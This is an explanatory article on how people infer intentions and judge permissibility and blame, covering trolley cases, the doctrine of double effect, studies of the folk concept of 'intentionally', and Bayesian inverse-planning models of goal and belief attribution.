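# How people infer others' intentions and judge what is morally permissible: computational models, experiments and formal definitions of AI intent

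## What are people judging when they ask what someone meant to do?

When people watch someone act, they usually infer what the person was trying to achieve. That inference affects whether they think the act was allowed and how much they blame the person. Philosophers have long studied these judgments through hard cases, and psychologists have run experiments on them since Jean Piaget's work with children in the 1930s. Over roughly the last two decades, cognitive scientists have built mathematical models that reproduce many of these judgments, and computer scientists have begun to write formal definitions of intention for AI systems. All of this work depends on a few distinctions that people blur in ordinary speech.

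A shopping trip is enough to bring them out. A woman drives to the supermarket and comes home with food for the week. Her car also puts some exhaust into the air of her street, as she knew it would. (The example adapts one from Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*.) An onlooker could ask:

- What was she trying to do?
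- Did she pollute the street intentionally?
- Was it permissible for her to drive?

She was trying to get food, and nobody would say she was also trying to put exhaust into the street. Whether she polluted the street intentionally is less clear, because she knew about the exhaust and drove anyway, but the exhaust didn't help her get food. Someone could think she was allowed to drive whether or not they think she polluted the street intentionally.

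Suppose a woman drives to the supermarket to buy food. An *end* is an outcome a person acts to achieve, here having food in the house. A *means* is something the person brings about because it leads to the end, such as getting the car to the supermarket. A *side effect* is an outcome the person foresees but pursues neither as an end nor as a means, such as the car's exhaust. If the engine also wakes a neighbour she didn't know was asleep, that is an *accident*, because she did not foresee it.

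Three states of mind lie behind the act. A *belief* is something she takes to be true, such as that the supermarket is open. A *desire* is something she would like to be the case, such as having a full fridge or the rain stopping. Her *intention* is what she is trying to bring about by acting, either as an end or as a means to it. Here she intends to buy groceries and to drive to the supermarket. Intending something takes more than wanting it, because it also involves commitment to a plan. She can want cake the whole time she is in the shop without ever deciding to buy one. This commitment is central to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention, on which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues build. She also doesn't have to like what she intends, since people regret many of the means they use but still intend them.

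Finally, an *intentional action* is something people would say she did intentionally. Driving to the shop is a plain example, since she also intended it, but someone can do a thing intentionally without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a case that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe. A man's job is to pump water into the cistern of a house. He finds out that the water is poisonous and keeps pumping. Harming the household is neither his end nor his means, so he does not intend it, but the entry concludes that he poisons them intentionally. "He intended it" and "he did it intentionally" therefore need separate treatment, especially because people call harmful side effects intentional more readily than helpful ones.

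### Permissibility and blame

The same movement can serve different intentions, and moral judgment depends on the intention. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises a hand and hits a person who has just got up from her chair. Observers may hold the hand-raiser more culpable if the intention was to hit her than if it was to answer a question.

But people make more than one kind of moral judgment. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, begins with two men who drive home drunk from the same bar and lose control on the same icy roads. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits a girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts, as Cushman describes the law, Hal can expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. Their conduct seems equally wrong, but few people would be comfortable giving both the same sentence.

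A *permissibility judgment* is about whether an act is morally allowed, while *blame* is about how much a person deserves criticism for what happened. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, Malle (2021) adds that people typically ask about permissibility before anyone has acted ("may I?"). They assign blame afterwards, for accidents as well as deliberate acts, and consider whether the person could and should have prevented the outcome.

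Cushman measured the difference with eight stories, each in eight versions, and asked each group of participants a different question. In one story, Jenny is welding two pieces of metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds one of them. The versions independently varied what she wanted (to burn her partner's hand or only to join the metal), what she expected (that the heat would travel and burn the hand or that there would be no injury), and what happened (the partner got burned or let go in time). The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained.

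| Question | Belief that harm would follow | Desire for harm | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How permissible or forbidden was it? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

An action's outcome has little effect on whether people judge it permissible, but a good deal of effect on blame. Blame also depends on who caused the harm, sometimes in surprising ways. If Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, people blame her less when the partner then picks up another hot piece of metal and gets burned than when nobody gets hurt.

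If Jenny expects the burn but doesn't want it, the burn is a side effect. Expecting harm explained three times as much of the variation in permissibility judgments as wanting it did. To test whether *intending* a harm makes an act worse than merely foreseeing it, researchers have to compare cases where the agent foresees the harm either way.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how cleanly these judgments separate. Malle lists several studies in which ratings of "wrong", "impermissible" and "blameworthy" were much alike. He suspects this is because the researchers asked about finished acts and used rating scales, which may have led people to treat the questions as one. The newer review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, supports a real difference, with wrongness depending mainly on states of mind, and blame and punishment depending on outcomes as well. They add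 that part of the outcome's influence probably arises because people who see a bad result infer that the person was careless, which is itself a fact about the person's mind. The outcome still has some direct effect, especially on punishment. A model that reproduces permissibility judgments may still predict blame poorly.

### The side track, the loop track and double effect

Most research on intention and permissibility uses variants of one story. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where there is one man. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) gave the choice to a passer-by at a switch, and later experimenters adopted her two versions.

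In the *side track* case, the trolley is heading for five people. Throwing the switch sends it down a branch line, where it will kill one person. The five survive because the trolley has gone elsewhere.

On the *loop track*, the branch rejoins the main line, so a diverted trolley would reach the five people from the other side if the one man on the loop were not heavy enough for his body to stop it.

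In both stories, the passer-by does the same thing, knows the same things, and saves five people but kills one. The one man's being hit is a side effect of saving the five on the side track, but it is the means of saving them on the loop. To tell the two apart, Thomson asks whether the passer-by could still save the five if the one man had vanished just before the passer-by started. This is possible on the side track but not on the loop.

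This difference is morally important under the *doctrine of double effect*, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. According to the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The good must also be important enough to justify the harm.

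Without that last condition, which people often leave out, the doctrine seems to permit anything as long as one aims at something else. Foot counters this reading with a case of merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous. They want only the money, and the deaths are not part of their plan, but they are still murderers because earning a living could never justify such a harm. Foot also borrows two terms from Jeremy Bentham. *Direct intention* covers ends and means, and *oblique intention* covers consequences that a person foresees but does not aim at.

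The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* discusses a well-known weak point in the doctrine, called the problem of closeness. Strictly speaking, the agent in the loop case needs the man to be hit but doesn't need him to die, since the plan would work just as well if he survived. His death could therefore be called a mere side effect. Foot thought that this kind of distinction made nonsense of the doctrine. She imagined cave explorers who dynamite a fat man out of the only exit and then explain that they never meant to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. She admitted that it is hard to draw the line in a principled way, and the encyclopedia entry reports no clear resolution since.

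Neither Foot nor Thomson ended up relying on the doctrine. Foot came to think that a duty not to injure, stricter than the duty to give aid, explained her cases better. Thomson judged it permissible to turn the trolley in both stories, because she could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference. Ordinary respondents seem to disagree with her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite work by John Mikhail in which people found throwing the switch less permissible on the loop than on the side track. The doctrine could describe people's judgments well and still be mistaken as an ethical principle.

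People disagree even about the side-track case, and their answers depend on how the question is worded. In a study by Malle's group, 65% of participants called switching permissible, but 49% of a second group called the decision to switch morally wrong, more than the roughly 35% expected if "morally wrong" meant "not permissible".

### Graphs, counterfactuals and Bayes' rule

Thomson's vanishing man is a *counterfactual*, a supposition about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Researchers handle such suppositions systematically by drawing a *causal graph*, in which each point stands for something that can turn out in more than one way and each arrow stands for a direct influence. In the graph for the side track, an arrow runs from the position of the switch to the route of the trolley. Two more arrows run from the route, one to whether the trolley hits the five and one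 to whether it hits the one. The graph for the loop has an additional arrow, from whether the trolley hits the one to whether it hits the five.

The graph becomes a causal model when we add rules for how each point depends on the points that feed into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that such a model determines whether a counterfactual claim about the system is true, or how probable it is. To evaluate a claim, we change the one thing in question, leave the other rules alone and follow the arrows. The five still live if we remove the man from the side-track graph, but they die if we remove him from the loop graph.

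A graph of this kind takes the facts as given, but people observing others usually have to infer beliefs and desires from behaviour, because they cannot see them directly. *Bayes' rule* is the standard mathematical rule for inferring a hidden source from evidence. Suppose a shop buys 80% of its light bulbs from maker A and 20% from maker B, and that 5% of A's bulbs flicker, compared with 40% of B's. If a customer's unlabelled bulb flickers, which maker is it most likely to have come from?

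Out of every 100 bulbs, A supplies 80, of which 4 flicker, and B supplies 20, of which 8 flicker. That makes 12 flickering bulbs, 8 of them from B, so the probability that B made this one is 8/12, or about 67%. Before the customer switched it on, the probability was 20%. In symbols:

P(B | flicker) = P(flicker | B) × P(B) / P(flicker) = 0.40 × 0.20 / 0.12 ≈ 0.67

The rule combines how plausible each explanation was beforehand with how well it predicts the evidence. B's bulbs are eight times as likely to flicker as A's, but A supplies four times as many, so it is far from certain that a flickering bulb came from B. *Inverse planning*, the method behind most models of how people infer intentions, applies the same rule, with a person's possible goals and beliefs in place of the two makers and the person's action in place of the flicker.

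A *computational model* of a judgment is a procedure that takes a description of a situation and produces a number that researchers can compare with people's answers. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had 100 people read side-track stories that varied who was on each track and how many people there were. Participants answered yes or no to whether throwing the switch was morally permissible, and to whether the agent had thrown it in order to kill the people on the side track. For each story, the model produced a number between 0 and 1 that could be compared with the proportion of yes answers. The two correlated at 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. *Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) took a similar approach to moving scenes, using a model that combines an account of the physics with an account of the agent's mind, and tested the model's numbers in three experiments.

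A close match between a model's output and people's judgments does not show that people go through the same steps as the model. Quite different procedures can produce similar numbers, and modellers can usually adjust a few quantities to improve the fit. Running rival procedures on the same stories is more informative. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did this with one version that used only intentions, another that only counted lives, and a third that combined the two.

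## What does the ordinary concept of intentional action contain?

To model how people use the word "intentionally", we first need to know what they mean by it. Philosophers had long relied on their own intuitions about this, and they disagreed. For *The Folk Concept of Intentionality* (1997), the psychologist Bertram Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked ordinary speakers instead. Malle and Nelson describe these studies at length in *Judging Mens Rea* (2003), as part of their argument that courts should use such words the way ordinary people do.

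In the first study, participants read 20 short descriptions of behaviour and rated each from 0 (not at all intentional) to 7 (completely intentional). Two people's ratings correlated at 0.64 on average, and one person's ratings correlated at 0.80 with those of the rest of the group. Malle and Knobe also calculated a reliability of 0.99 for the whole group's average ratings. Averaging over many raters brings that figure close to 1 even when individuals differ a fair amount, so 0.64 is a better guide to how far two people would agree.

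About half of the participants first read a definition of acting intentionally as having a reason for the act and choosing to do it. The definition had no effect on agreement, which suggests that people used a concept they already had. Malle and Nelson suspect that legal definitions of intention may likewise have little effect on jurors. This doesn't quite follow, because the definition in the study was close to what people already thought, and one that contradicted their usage might have changed their answers. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* (Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with 46 people and then with 817. Agreement was high both times, and the definition again made no detectable difference.

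### Four components people mention and one they don't

Malle and Knobe next asked 159 students what it means to say that somebody performed an action intentionally. Twenty gave only synonyms, such as "on purpose". Four ideas kept coming up in the other answers.

| Component | Share of definitions | What the definition had to mention |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | 51% | Deciding, choosing, planning or meaning to do it |
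| Belief | 39% | Thinking beforehand about the act or its consequences |
| Desire | 27% | Wanting an outcome or having it as a goal |
| Awareness | 23% | Knowing what one is doing while doing it |

Nobody mentioned all four components, and over half of those who gave more than a synonym mentioned just one. Malle and Knobe therefore assembled the concept from many partial answers. Malle and Nelson think the answers were short because the question did not ask for a complete definition, and note that people who named several components distinguished carefully between them.

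The fifth component, skill, was missing from the definitions. Malle and Knobe found it with a story about a novice at darts who hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on his first try. His partner calls it a fluke, so he throws again and misses badly. Of 141 students, 77% agreed that he had wanted to hit the triple 20, but only 16% said that he had hit it intentionally the first time. In another version he hits it twice in a row, and 55% said that the *first* hit was intentional. The second hit couldn't have changed the first, but it gave people evidence that he could aim.

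### How the components fit together

In the model that came out of these studies, a desire for an outcome and a belief that an action leads to it together produce an intention to perform the action. The person acts intentionally if she then carries out that intention through skill rather than luck and is aware of what she is doing.

Malle and Knobe tested most of this with a coin toss. David and his friends can't agree on whether to go to a film, so David flips a coin, and it lands on tails. Versions of the story differed in whether he wanted to see the film, had heard that tails stood for going, and had learned to make a coin land the way he wants. When David wanted to see the film and knew what tails stood for, 81% of participants said he had tried to get tails. Without the desire, this fell to 31%, and without the belief to 21%. Skill affected whether participants said he had made the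 coin land on tails *intentionally*. When David had the belief and the desire, 76% said so if he also had the skill, compared with 3% if he didn't.

A person can have the desire, the belief and the skill needed to do something and still do it unintentionally. Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, give the example of a basketball player who wants to win and thinks that a foul would help, but then fouls an opponent by accident. She had no intention to foul, and philosophers added intention to the older belief-and-desire definitions to deal with cases like this. The belief that an action will bring about an outcome can apparently be very weak. In one of their own studies, Quillien and German found that people call an outcome intentional even when the agent thought it was unlikely.

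Awareness has the least support of the five components. Every version of the coin story implied that David knew what he was doing, so the experiment can't show how people judge an action when only awareness is missing. Suppose a woman means to lock her front door, turns the key as she does every morning while absorbed in a phone call, and doesn't notice doing it. She had the desire, the belief, the intention and the skill. According to the model, she did not lock the door intentionally, but many people might say she did. Philosophers have argued since Anscombe about whether acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing.

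Skill raises a different problem. It comes in degrees, while an act is either intentional or not, so we need to know how much skill is enough. We witness far more behaviour than we could evaluate, and Kelley (2026), in *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, argues that the concept of intentional action helps us decide which of it to evaluate first. The amount of skill we require would then depend partly on this purpose. If so, people should require less skill when an act matters morally, and they seem to. Knobe reported that people largely disregard skill when judging an act with moral consequences, although they take it into account for an almost identical act without them. Malle, in *The Moral Dimension of Intentionality Judgments*, noted that this finding raised doubts about whether people apply the concept consistently, and perhaps about whether it is a single concept.

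### Does acting intentionally require intending the act?

The case of David without his skill shows that someone can try to do a thing, and succeed, without doing it intentionally. Philosophers have argued more about whether someone can do a thing intentionally without intending to do it. According to the *simple view*, this is impossible. The man who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house seems to be a counterexample, but his case involves serious harm, which may affect people's judgment. Bratman's best-known counterexample involves no harm.

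Bratman argues against the simple view, on which doing something intentionally requires intending to do it. In his example, a man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and in each he tries to hit a target with a missile. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but he goes for both because this gives him a better chance of hitting one. He skilfully hits the first, and surely does so intentionally. On the simple view, he must have intended to hit it. But he was going for the second target in just the same way, so he must have intended to hit that one too. Bratman thinks it would be irrational to have both intentions while knowing that they can't be fulfilled together, because intentions are commitments that have to fit into one plan. Since the man doesn't seem irrational, Bratman concludes that he intended neither hit in particular.

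A defender of the simple view can reply that it is fine to intend each of two incompatible things as long as one would settle for either. The case therefore works only if a rational person's intentions must be achievable together.

Bratman's alternative is the *single phenomenon view*, which says that to do X intentionally a person has to intend something relevant, but not necessarily X. The player might have intended to hit one target or the other. Bratman's example also complicates the coin study, because the player tries to hit each target without intending to hit that particular one. Malle and Knobe asked whether David had *tried* to get tails and treated the answer as a judgment about his intention.

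Some philosophers think that even Bratman's view requires too much for an action to be intentional. Ann Bumpus connects intentions with planning and means-end reasoning, and holds that people do many things spontaneously and intentionally without any intention. Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021), in *Folk psychology and proximal intentions*, tested whether ordinary people agree. Their 197 participants read nine everyday stories, eight of which the paper reports, and rated statements about them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In one story, a skateboarder almost knocks Ivan over, and Ivan immediately shouts an obscenity, which upsets a professor walking behind him. Participants agreed that Ivan intended to shout (5.55) and that he shouted intentionally (5.98). They denied that he intended to upset the professor (1.63) and that he did so intentionally (1.53).

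The other reported stories gave similar results. In a second study of 231 people using the same eight stories, Mele and colleagues asked whether the agent "had an intention" to perform the act "right then", and the answers hardly changed. Across both studies, no more than 6% of the responses to any story treated an act as intentional but not intended, or the reverse. Even using a turn signal out of habit counted as both intentional and intended. This is a little hard to reconcile with the awareness component, although the story does not say whether the driver noticed himself signalling.

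These results count against Bumpus's view as an account of the ordinary concept. They don't favour Bratman's view over the simple view, since both predict that the two judgments will match in cases like these. Mele and colleagues reject the simple view on other grounds. Participants also rated the "intended" and "intentionally" statements for each story together, which may have encouraged matching answers.

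Researchers need outcomes that an agent foresees but doesn't aim at in order to separate the two views, but the agents in these stories didn't foresee most of the unintended outcomes. In the clearest exception, a driver notices a small plastic bag, doesn't care about it and drives over it. The average ratings for this case were 4.2 for "intended" and 4.38 for "intentionally", close to the midpoint of 4, and individual answers varied widely.

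Judgments about what an agent intended and what the agent did intentionally differ more clearly when a side effect is morally bad. Knobe and Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, review evidence that people judge what an agent intended by the agent's state of mind, but judge what the agent did intentionally partly by whether the behaviour is good or bad. For instance, people say that a company chairman who knowingly damages the environment for profit does so intentionally. If such answers reflect the concept itself, they count against the simple view. But they may instead depend on which answers people are offered. According to *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, people rarely call a bad side effect intentional when they can choose among several descriptions of what the agent did, and they distinguish doing it "knowingly" from doing it "intentionally".

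### How people apply the concept

People's written definitions need not match how they judge cases. They left skill out of their definitions but relied on it heavily in their judgments, and they may also skip components that they did list.

Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, told 56 students about a rich businessman who gives $10 million to a school system for underprivileged children. In one version, he freely decides to give the money. In the other, a group breaks into his home, ties him up and threatens to kill him unless he pays. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how intentionally he performed concrete actions, such as calling his accountant and writing the cheque, and more abstract ones, such as helping the children and doing a good deed.

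| How the act was described | Free donation | Donation under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Concretely | 6.18 | 4.76 |
| Abstractly | 5.68 | 2.44 |

The threat lowered both ratings, but the abstract one far more. Monroe and colleagues explain the difference by motive. A man who pays to stay alive does not have the motive that "helping the children" suggests, whereas people can call writing a cheque intentional without asking why he wrote it. One of the three abstract descriptions was "give money to a charitable cause", which was his means of staying alive. He intended to do that if intention covers means as well as ends, yet the average rating for the abstract descriptions fell well below the midpoint.

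The result also challenges Kelley's argument that people can usually tell whether an act is intentional without knowing much about its context, including whether anyone coerced the agent. The claim seems roughly right for writing a cheque but wrong for helping children.

The way someone explains an act can change whether people judge it intentional. Malle (1997), in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, used two ambiguous acts, a woman driving above the speed limit and a man interrupting his mother. People considered the acts intentional when the description gave the agent's reason, and unintentional when it gave a cause that involved no reasoning.

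### Does the word have more than one sense?

Perhaps no single list of components fits all these judgments because "intentionally" doesn't always mean the same thing. Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski suggested in 2007 that "she did it intentionally" sometimes means that she had a motive to do it and sometimes that she knew her action would result in it. The businessman under threat helped the children intentionally in the second sense but not the first. The same goes for the driver and the plastic bag, which could be why people's answers were so spread out.

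*Experimental philosophy and individual differences* describes a study in which Nichols and Ulatowski gave participants stories about harmful and helpful side effects. Only about a third said the harmful side effect was intentional and the helpful one was not. The rest divided about evenly between calling both intentional, as the knowledge sense implies, and calling neither intentional, as the motive sense implies.

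Fiery Cushman and Alfred Mele (2008) proposed that people have two and a half concepts of intentional action. One is based on the agent's desires and another on the agent's beliefs. The half is a principle based on moral judgment, and they left open whether it is part of the meaning of "intentional" or a bias in how people use the word.

People may split this way because they have different concepts, or because each person is drawn to both answers and has to pick one. Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, argues for the second explanation for long-standing philosophical questions such as free will, but admits that the evidence is indirect. That explanation may or may not hold for "intentionally".

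The finding about "knowingly" is hard to interpret for a similar reason. "Intentionally" may have both a motive sense and a knowledge sense, so that people who can say "knowingly" no longer need "intentionally" for the knowledge sense. But people would give the same answers if "intentionally" had only the motive sense and they stretched it when a yes-or-no question gave them no better option. Quillien and German think that people have a single, simple concept of intentional action, which looks complicated because it is built on people's intuitions about causation.

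## How can an observer read goals and beliefs off behaviour?

In the stories about David and his coin, participants learned what he wanted, knew and could do. Inverse planning applies when an observer sees only what someone does. The observer starts from a rough idea of how people plan, and works back to the goals and beliefs that would have made the action a sensible choice.

### One step to the left

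Suppose Ana is standing in a street, with a café three steps to her left and a library three steps to her right. She takes a step to the left. How likely is it that she is going to the café?

We first need to know how good each step would be for each goal. Say Ana loses 1 point for every step. If she wants the café, setting off to the left will lose her 3 points in total, and setting off to the right will lose her 5, because she will have to take one step away and then four back. The *value* of an action is the total number of points lost, with a minus sign, so the left step has a value of −3 and the right step −5. If she wants the library, the values are swapped.

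Ana might still step the wrong way because she is distracted, say. Most models therefore make good actions likely rather than certain, using this rule:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) / total of exp(β × value) over all available actions

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and β (beta) is how reliably the agent chooses the better action. If β is 0, Ana picks a direction at random. If the two directions have values of −3 and −5, she picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 0.5, 88% when it is 1, and 99.8% when it is 3. Only the difference between the values matters, so the percentages would be the same for −103 and −105.

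If β is 1, Ana's step to the left has a probability of 0.88 if she wants the café and 0.12 if she wants the library. Bayes' rule combines these with how probable each goal was beforehand, which is called its *prior* probability. If both goals were equally probable:

P(café | left) = (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

If she takes another step to the left, the difference between the values is still 2 for each goal, so we repeat the calculation with 0.88 and 0.12 as the new priors, and the café's probability rises to 0.98. An observer who knew that Ana goes to the library nine times out of ten would give the café a probability of only 0.45 after one step and 0.86 after two. If there is a bakery just past the café, neither step helps to show whether she wants the café or the bakery.

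For settings more complicated than a street, researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*. This lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, where each action leads, and the reward or penalty it brings. The value of an action is the total reward, minus penalties, that the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards.

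### Aliens in a maze

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared this method with people's judgments in three experiments. In the first, 16 people from MIT's participant pool watched 99 clips of an "alien" moving through a simple maze with three places marked A, B and C. Each clip stopped before the alien arrived, and participants rated how likely it was to be heading for each place. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and rated how likely it was that the alien had been heading for each place at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw routes an alien had already taken and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

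Baker and colleagues tested three versions of inverse planning, each allowing different kinds of goal, and a rule of thumb that involves no planning. The table shows how well each correlated with people's average ratings. They calculated the correlations in a way that stops a version from scoring well just because it has more adjustable quantities.

| What the observer assumes | Goal now | Goal earlier | Next route |
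|---|---|---|---|
| The alien has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The alien may make a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The alien wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the rule of thumb in the bottom row does almost as well as the best version of inverse planning. When an alien walks straight to one place, its last move and its whole path point to the same goal. The last move and the whole path give different evidence in some of the clips where a wall has a gap in it. In these, the alien goes round the wall and then moves in a direction that fits A and B equally well. Participants thought A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The rule of thumb gives A and B nearly equal probabilities because it ignores everything before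 the last move. The case for inverse planning in this experiment therefore depends much more on these few clips than on the overall correlations.

Any theory of this kind faces the problem that a complicated enough goal can explain any path, and the third experiment dealt with this. If a man makes a small detour past a shop on his way home from work, he may have wanted to stop there or may just have wandered. If he also passes the shop on his way home from the doctor's, he probably means to go there. Goals with extra stops have lower prior probabilities, so under Bayes' rule they need stronger evidence. Participants were more likely to expect another detour when the earlier ones had been long, and when the alien had passed through the same square from different starting points. The version of the model that allowed stops closely matched how quickly participants became convinced that the alien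 would detour again.

Different versions did best in different experiments, and the best-fitting value of β ranged from 0.5 to 5. To check that they weren't just choosing a version to suit people's answers, Baker and colleagues calculated how well each version explained the aliens' movements, without using those answers. In every experiment, the version that explained the movements best also matched people's answers best. People may well infer what kind of goal someone has, as well as which goal it is.

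### The truck behind the building

The maze models assumed that the aliens could see everything, so the observer never had to infer what they believed. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped this assumption. In one scene, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. A building hides a second parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although there is none in the scene.

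These two conclusions depend on each other. If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped straight away, and if he had liked Lebanese food best, he would have stayed at the second truck. That leaves Mexican food, but wanting it explains the walk only if he thought he had a decent chance of finding it.

The researchers modelled this with a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the world and acts on beliefs about the rest. The observer weighs beliefs and desires in combination:

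P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percept, old beliefs) × P(percept | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

A *percept* is what the agent sees, and ∝ means "is proportional to", so we still have to divide by the total. The rightmost factor is how plausible the combination was to begin with. The other factors cover what the student could see from where he stood, how he should have changed his beliefs when he saw it, and how likely he was then to act as he did, which the model calculates with the β rule.

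Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenes. In a second experiment, 176 US residents saw only a person's route among three food carts and had to work out where each cart was. They knew which food he liked best, and that his two favourites might be closed. If he looks north, then west, then goes back north, his second choice is probably in the north and his favourite is in the west but closed.

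The researchers again compared the model with simpler ones. In one, the agent knows where everything is, so it has no false beliefs. In another, walking takes no effort. A third uses only cues from the agent's motion.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
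| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that can't represent false beliefs also predicts people's judgments about desires less accurately than the full model, which is good evidence that people infer beliefs and desires together. But the motion cues match people's judgments about beliefs as well as the full model does. Baker and colleagues point out that most of the cue-based predictions fall into two clusters, with little variation within each. They also had to fit the cue weights separately for each experiment, 10 in the first and 48 in the second, whereas the full model applies the same principles to both.

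The correlation of 0.91 for desires is also less impressive than it looks. The 73 scenes fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, the model had no detectable success in predicting how people's desire ratings differed, but those ratings hardly varied, so there was little left to predict. It did predict some of the variation in belief ratings within a type.

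### Helping and hindering

Sometimes what an agent wants depends on what somebody else wants. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), defined helping and hindering by giving one agent a stake in another's reward:

helper's reward = ρ × (reward expected for the other agent) − cost of the helper's own action

The agent is a helper if ρ (rho) is positive and a hinderer if it is negative. Pushing another agent towards a flower, moving a boulder out of its way and stepping aside look very different, but each can raise that agent's expected reward, so an observer can recognise them all as helping without a separate rule for each.

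Simple visual cues can predict people's judgements of goals as well as inverse planning does in a familiar setting, but in one study they worked badly in a new one. Twenty adults watched a large figure and a small one interact in 24 maze scenes, each stopped at four different points. They judged whether the large figure wanted to reach a flower, reach a tree, help the small figure or hinder it. The researchers compared inverse planning with a statistical model based on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures. The cue model matched the participants' judgements slightly better for the flower and the tree (correlations of 0.85 and 0.90, against 0.79 and 0.77). It did worse for helping and hindering (0.67 and 0.66, against 0.86 and 0.81), and mostly failed to distinguish the two. When the researchers fitted the cue model to scenes without a boulder and then applied it to scenes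 with one, its correlation fell to 0.42.

The planning model also failed to match people's judgments in one scene. The small figure has almost reached the room with the flower when the large one pushes it in that direction and then leaves for the tree. Participants saw strong evidence of helping. The model did not classify the push as help, because the small figure would have got there anyway and a helper could have saved itself the effort. People evidently don't expect helpers to avoid unnecessary effort.

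### What a cost reveals

An observer can learn something from a person's walk past a food truck because walking takes effort. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) builds a general theory around such costs. It proposes that people, from early childhood, expect others to choose whatever brings the most reward for the least cost. The utility of a plan is its reward minus its cost, and the probability that someone chooses it is proportional to exp(utility / κ). The noise term κ (kappa) plays the same role as 1/β, so a small κ means that the person reliably chooses the plan with the highest utility. An observer applies Bayes' rule to infer rewards and costs from what the person does.

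*What's worth the effort* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone who walks 10 feet, a mile or five miles to a coffee shop. We learn very little from a 10-foot walk, but a person who walks five miles must want the coffee enough to make up for the walk. The effort someone makes is a lower limit on how much they value the reward, and an effort they refuse to make is an upper limit. Refusals are therefore most informative when the effort is small. A person who won't cross the room for a coffee can't want it much, while one who won't walk five miles may still want it a good deal.

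Children seem to reason in this way. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed five-year-olds a puppet that took crackers when crackers and cookies were equally near, and cookies when the cookies were nearer. It had chosen each once, but the children concluded that it preferred crackers. In another study, two-year-olds watched one puppet work a toy easily and another struggle with it. Both puppets then refused to help. The children judged the struggling puppet nicer, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort.

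The evidence from infants is weaker. Liu and colleagues showed 24 ten-month-olds a figure that would jump a higher barrier to reach one character than to reach another. When the figure could then approach either with no barrier in the way, the infants looked longer if it went to the character it had done less for (28 seconds, against 22). Infants usually look longer at things they don't expect. A second experiment, with 24 other infants, used ramps of equal length and different steepness to rule out that infants were only tracking path length. The difference shrank to about three seconds and appeared only in infants who saw the less expected choice first. *Dangerous Ground* (2022) gives better evidence that infants have an abstract notion of an action's drawbacks. In that study, one-year-olds inferred how much a figure valued a goal from how far it could have fallen on the way, even though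 it never fell.

Costs and rewards are also hard to separate. Someone who walks five miles to a coffee shop might enjoy walking and not care much about coffee. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and look for another explanation only when that assumption doesn't explain the behaviour.

### People who plan badly

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say their theory is about how people *think* others decide, so it could be right even if people decide quite differently. This is their reply to the objection that people are often irrational, since they take detours for no reason, forget things and choose what they later regret. Baker and colleagues add that expecting others to be rational would explain why demonstrations of irrational choice surprise us so much.

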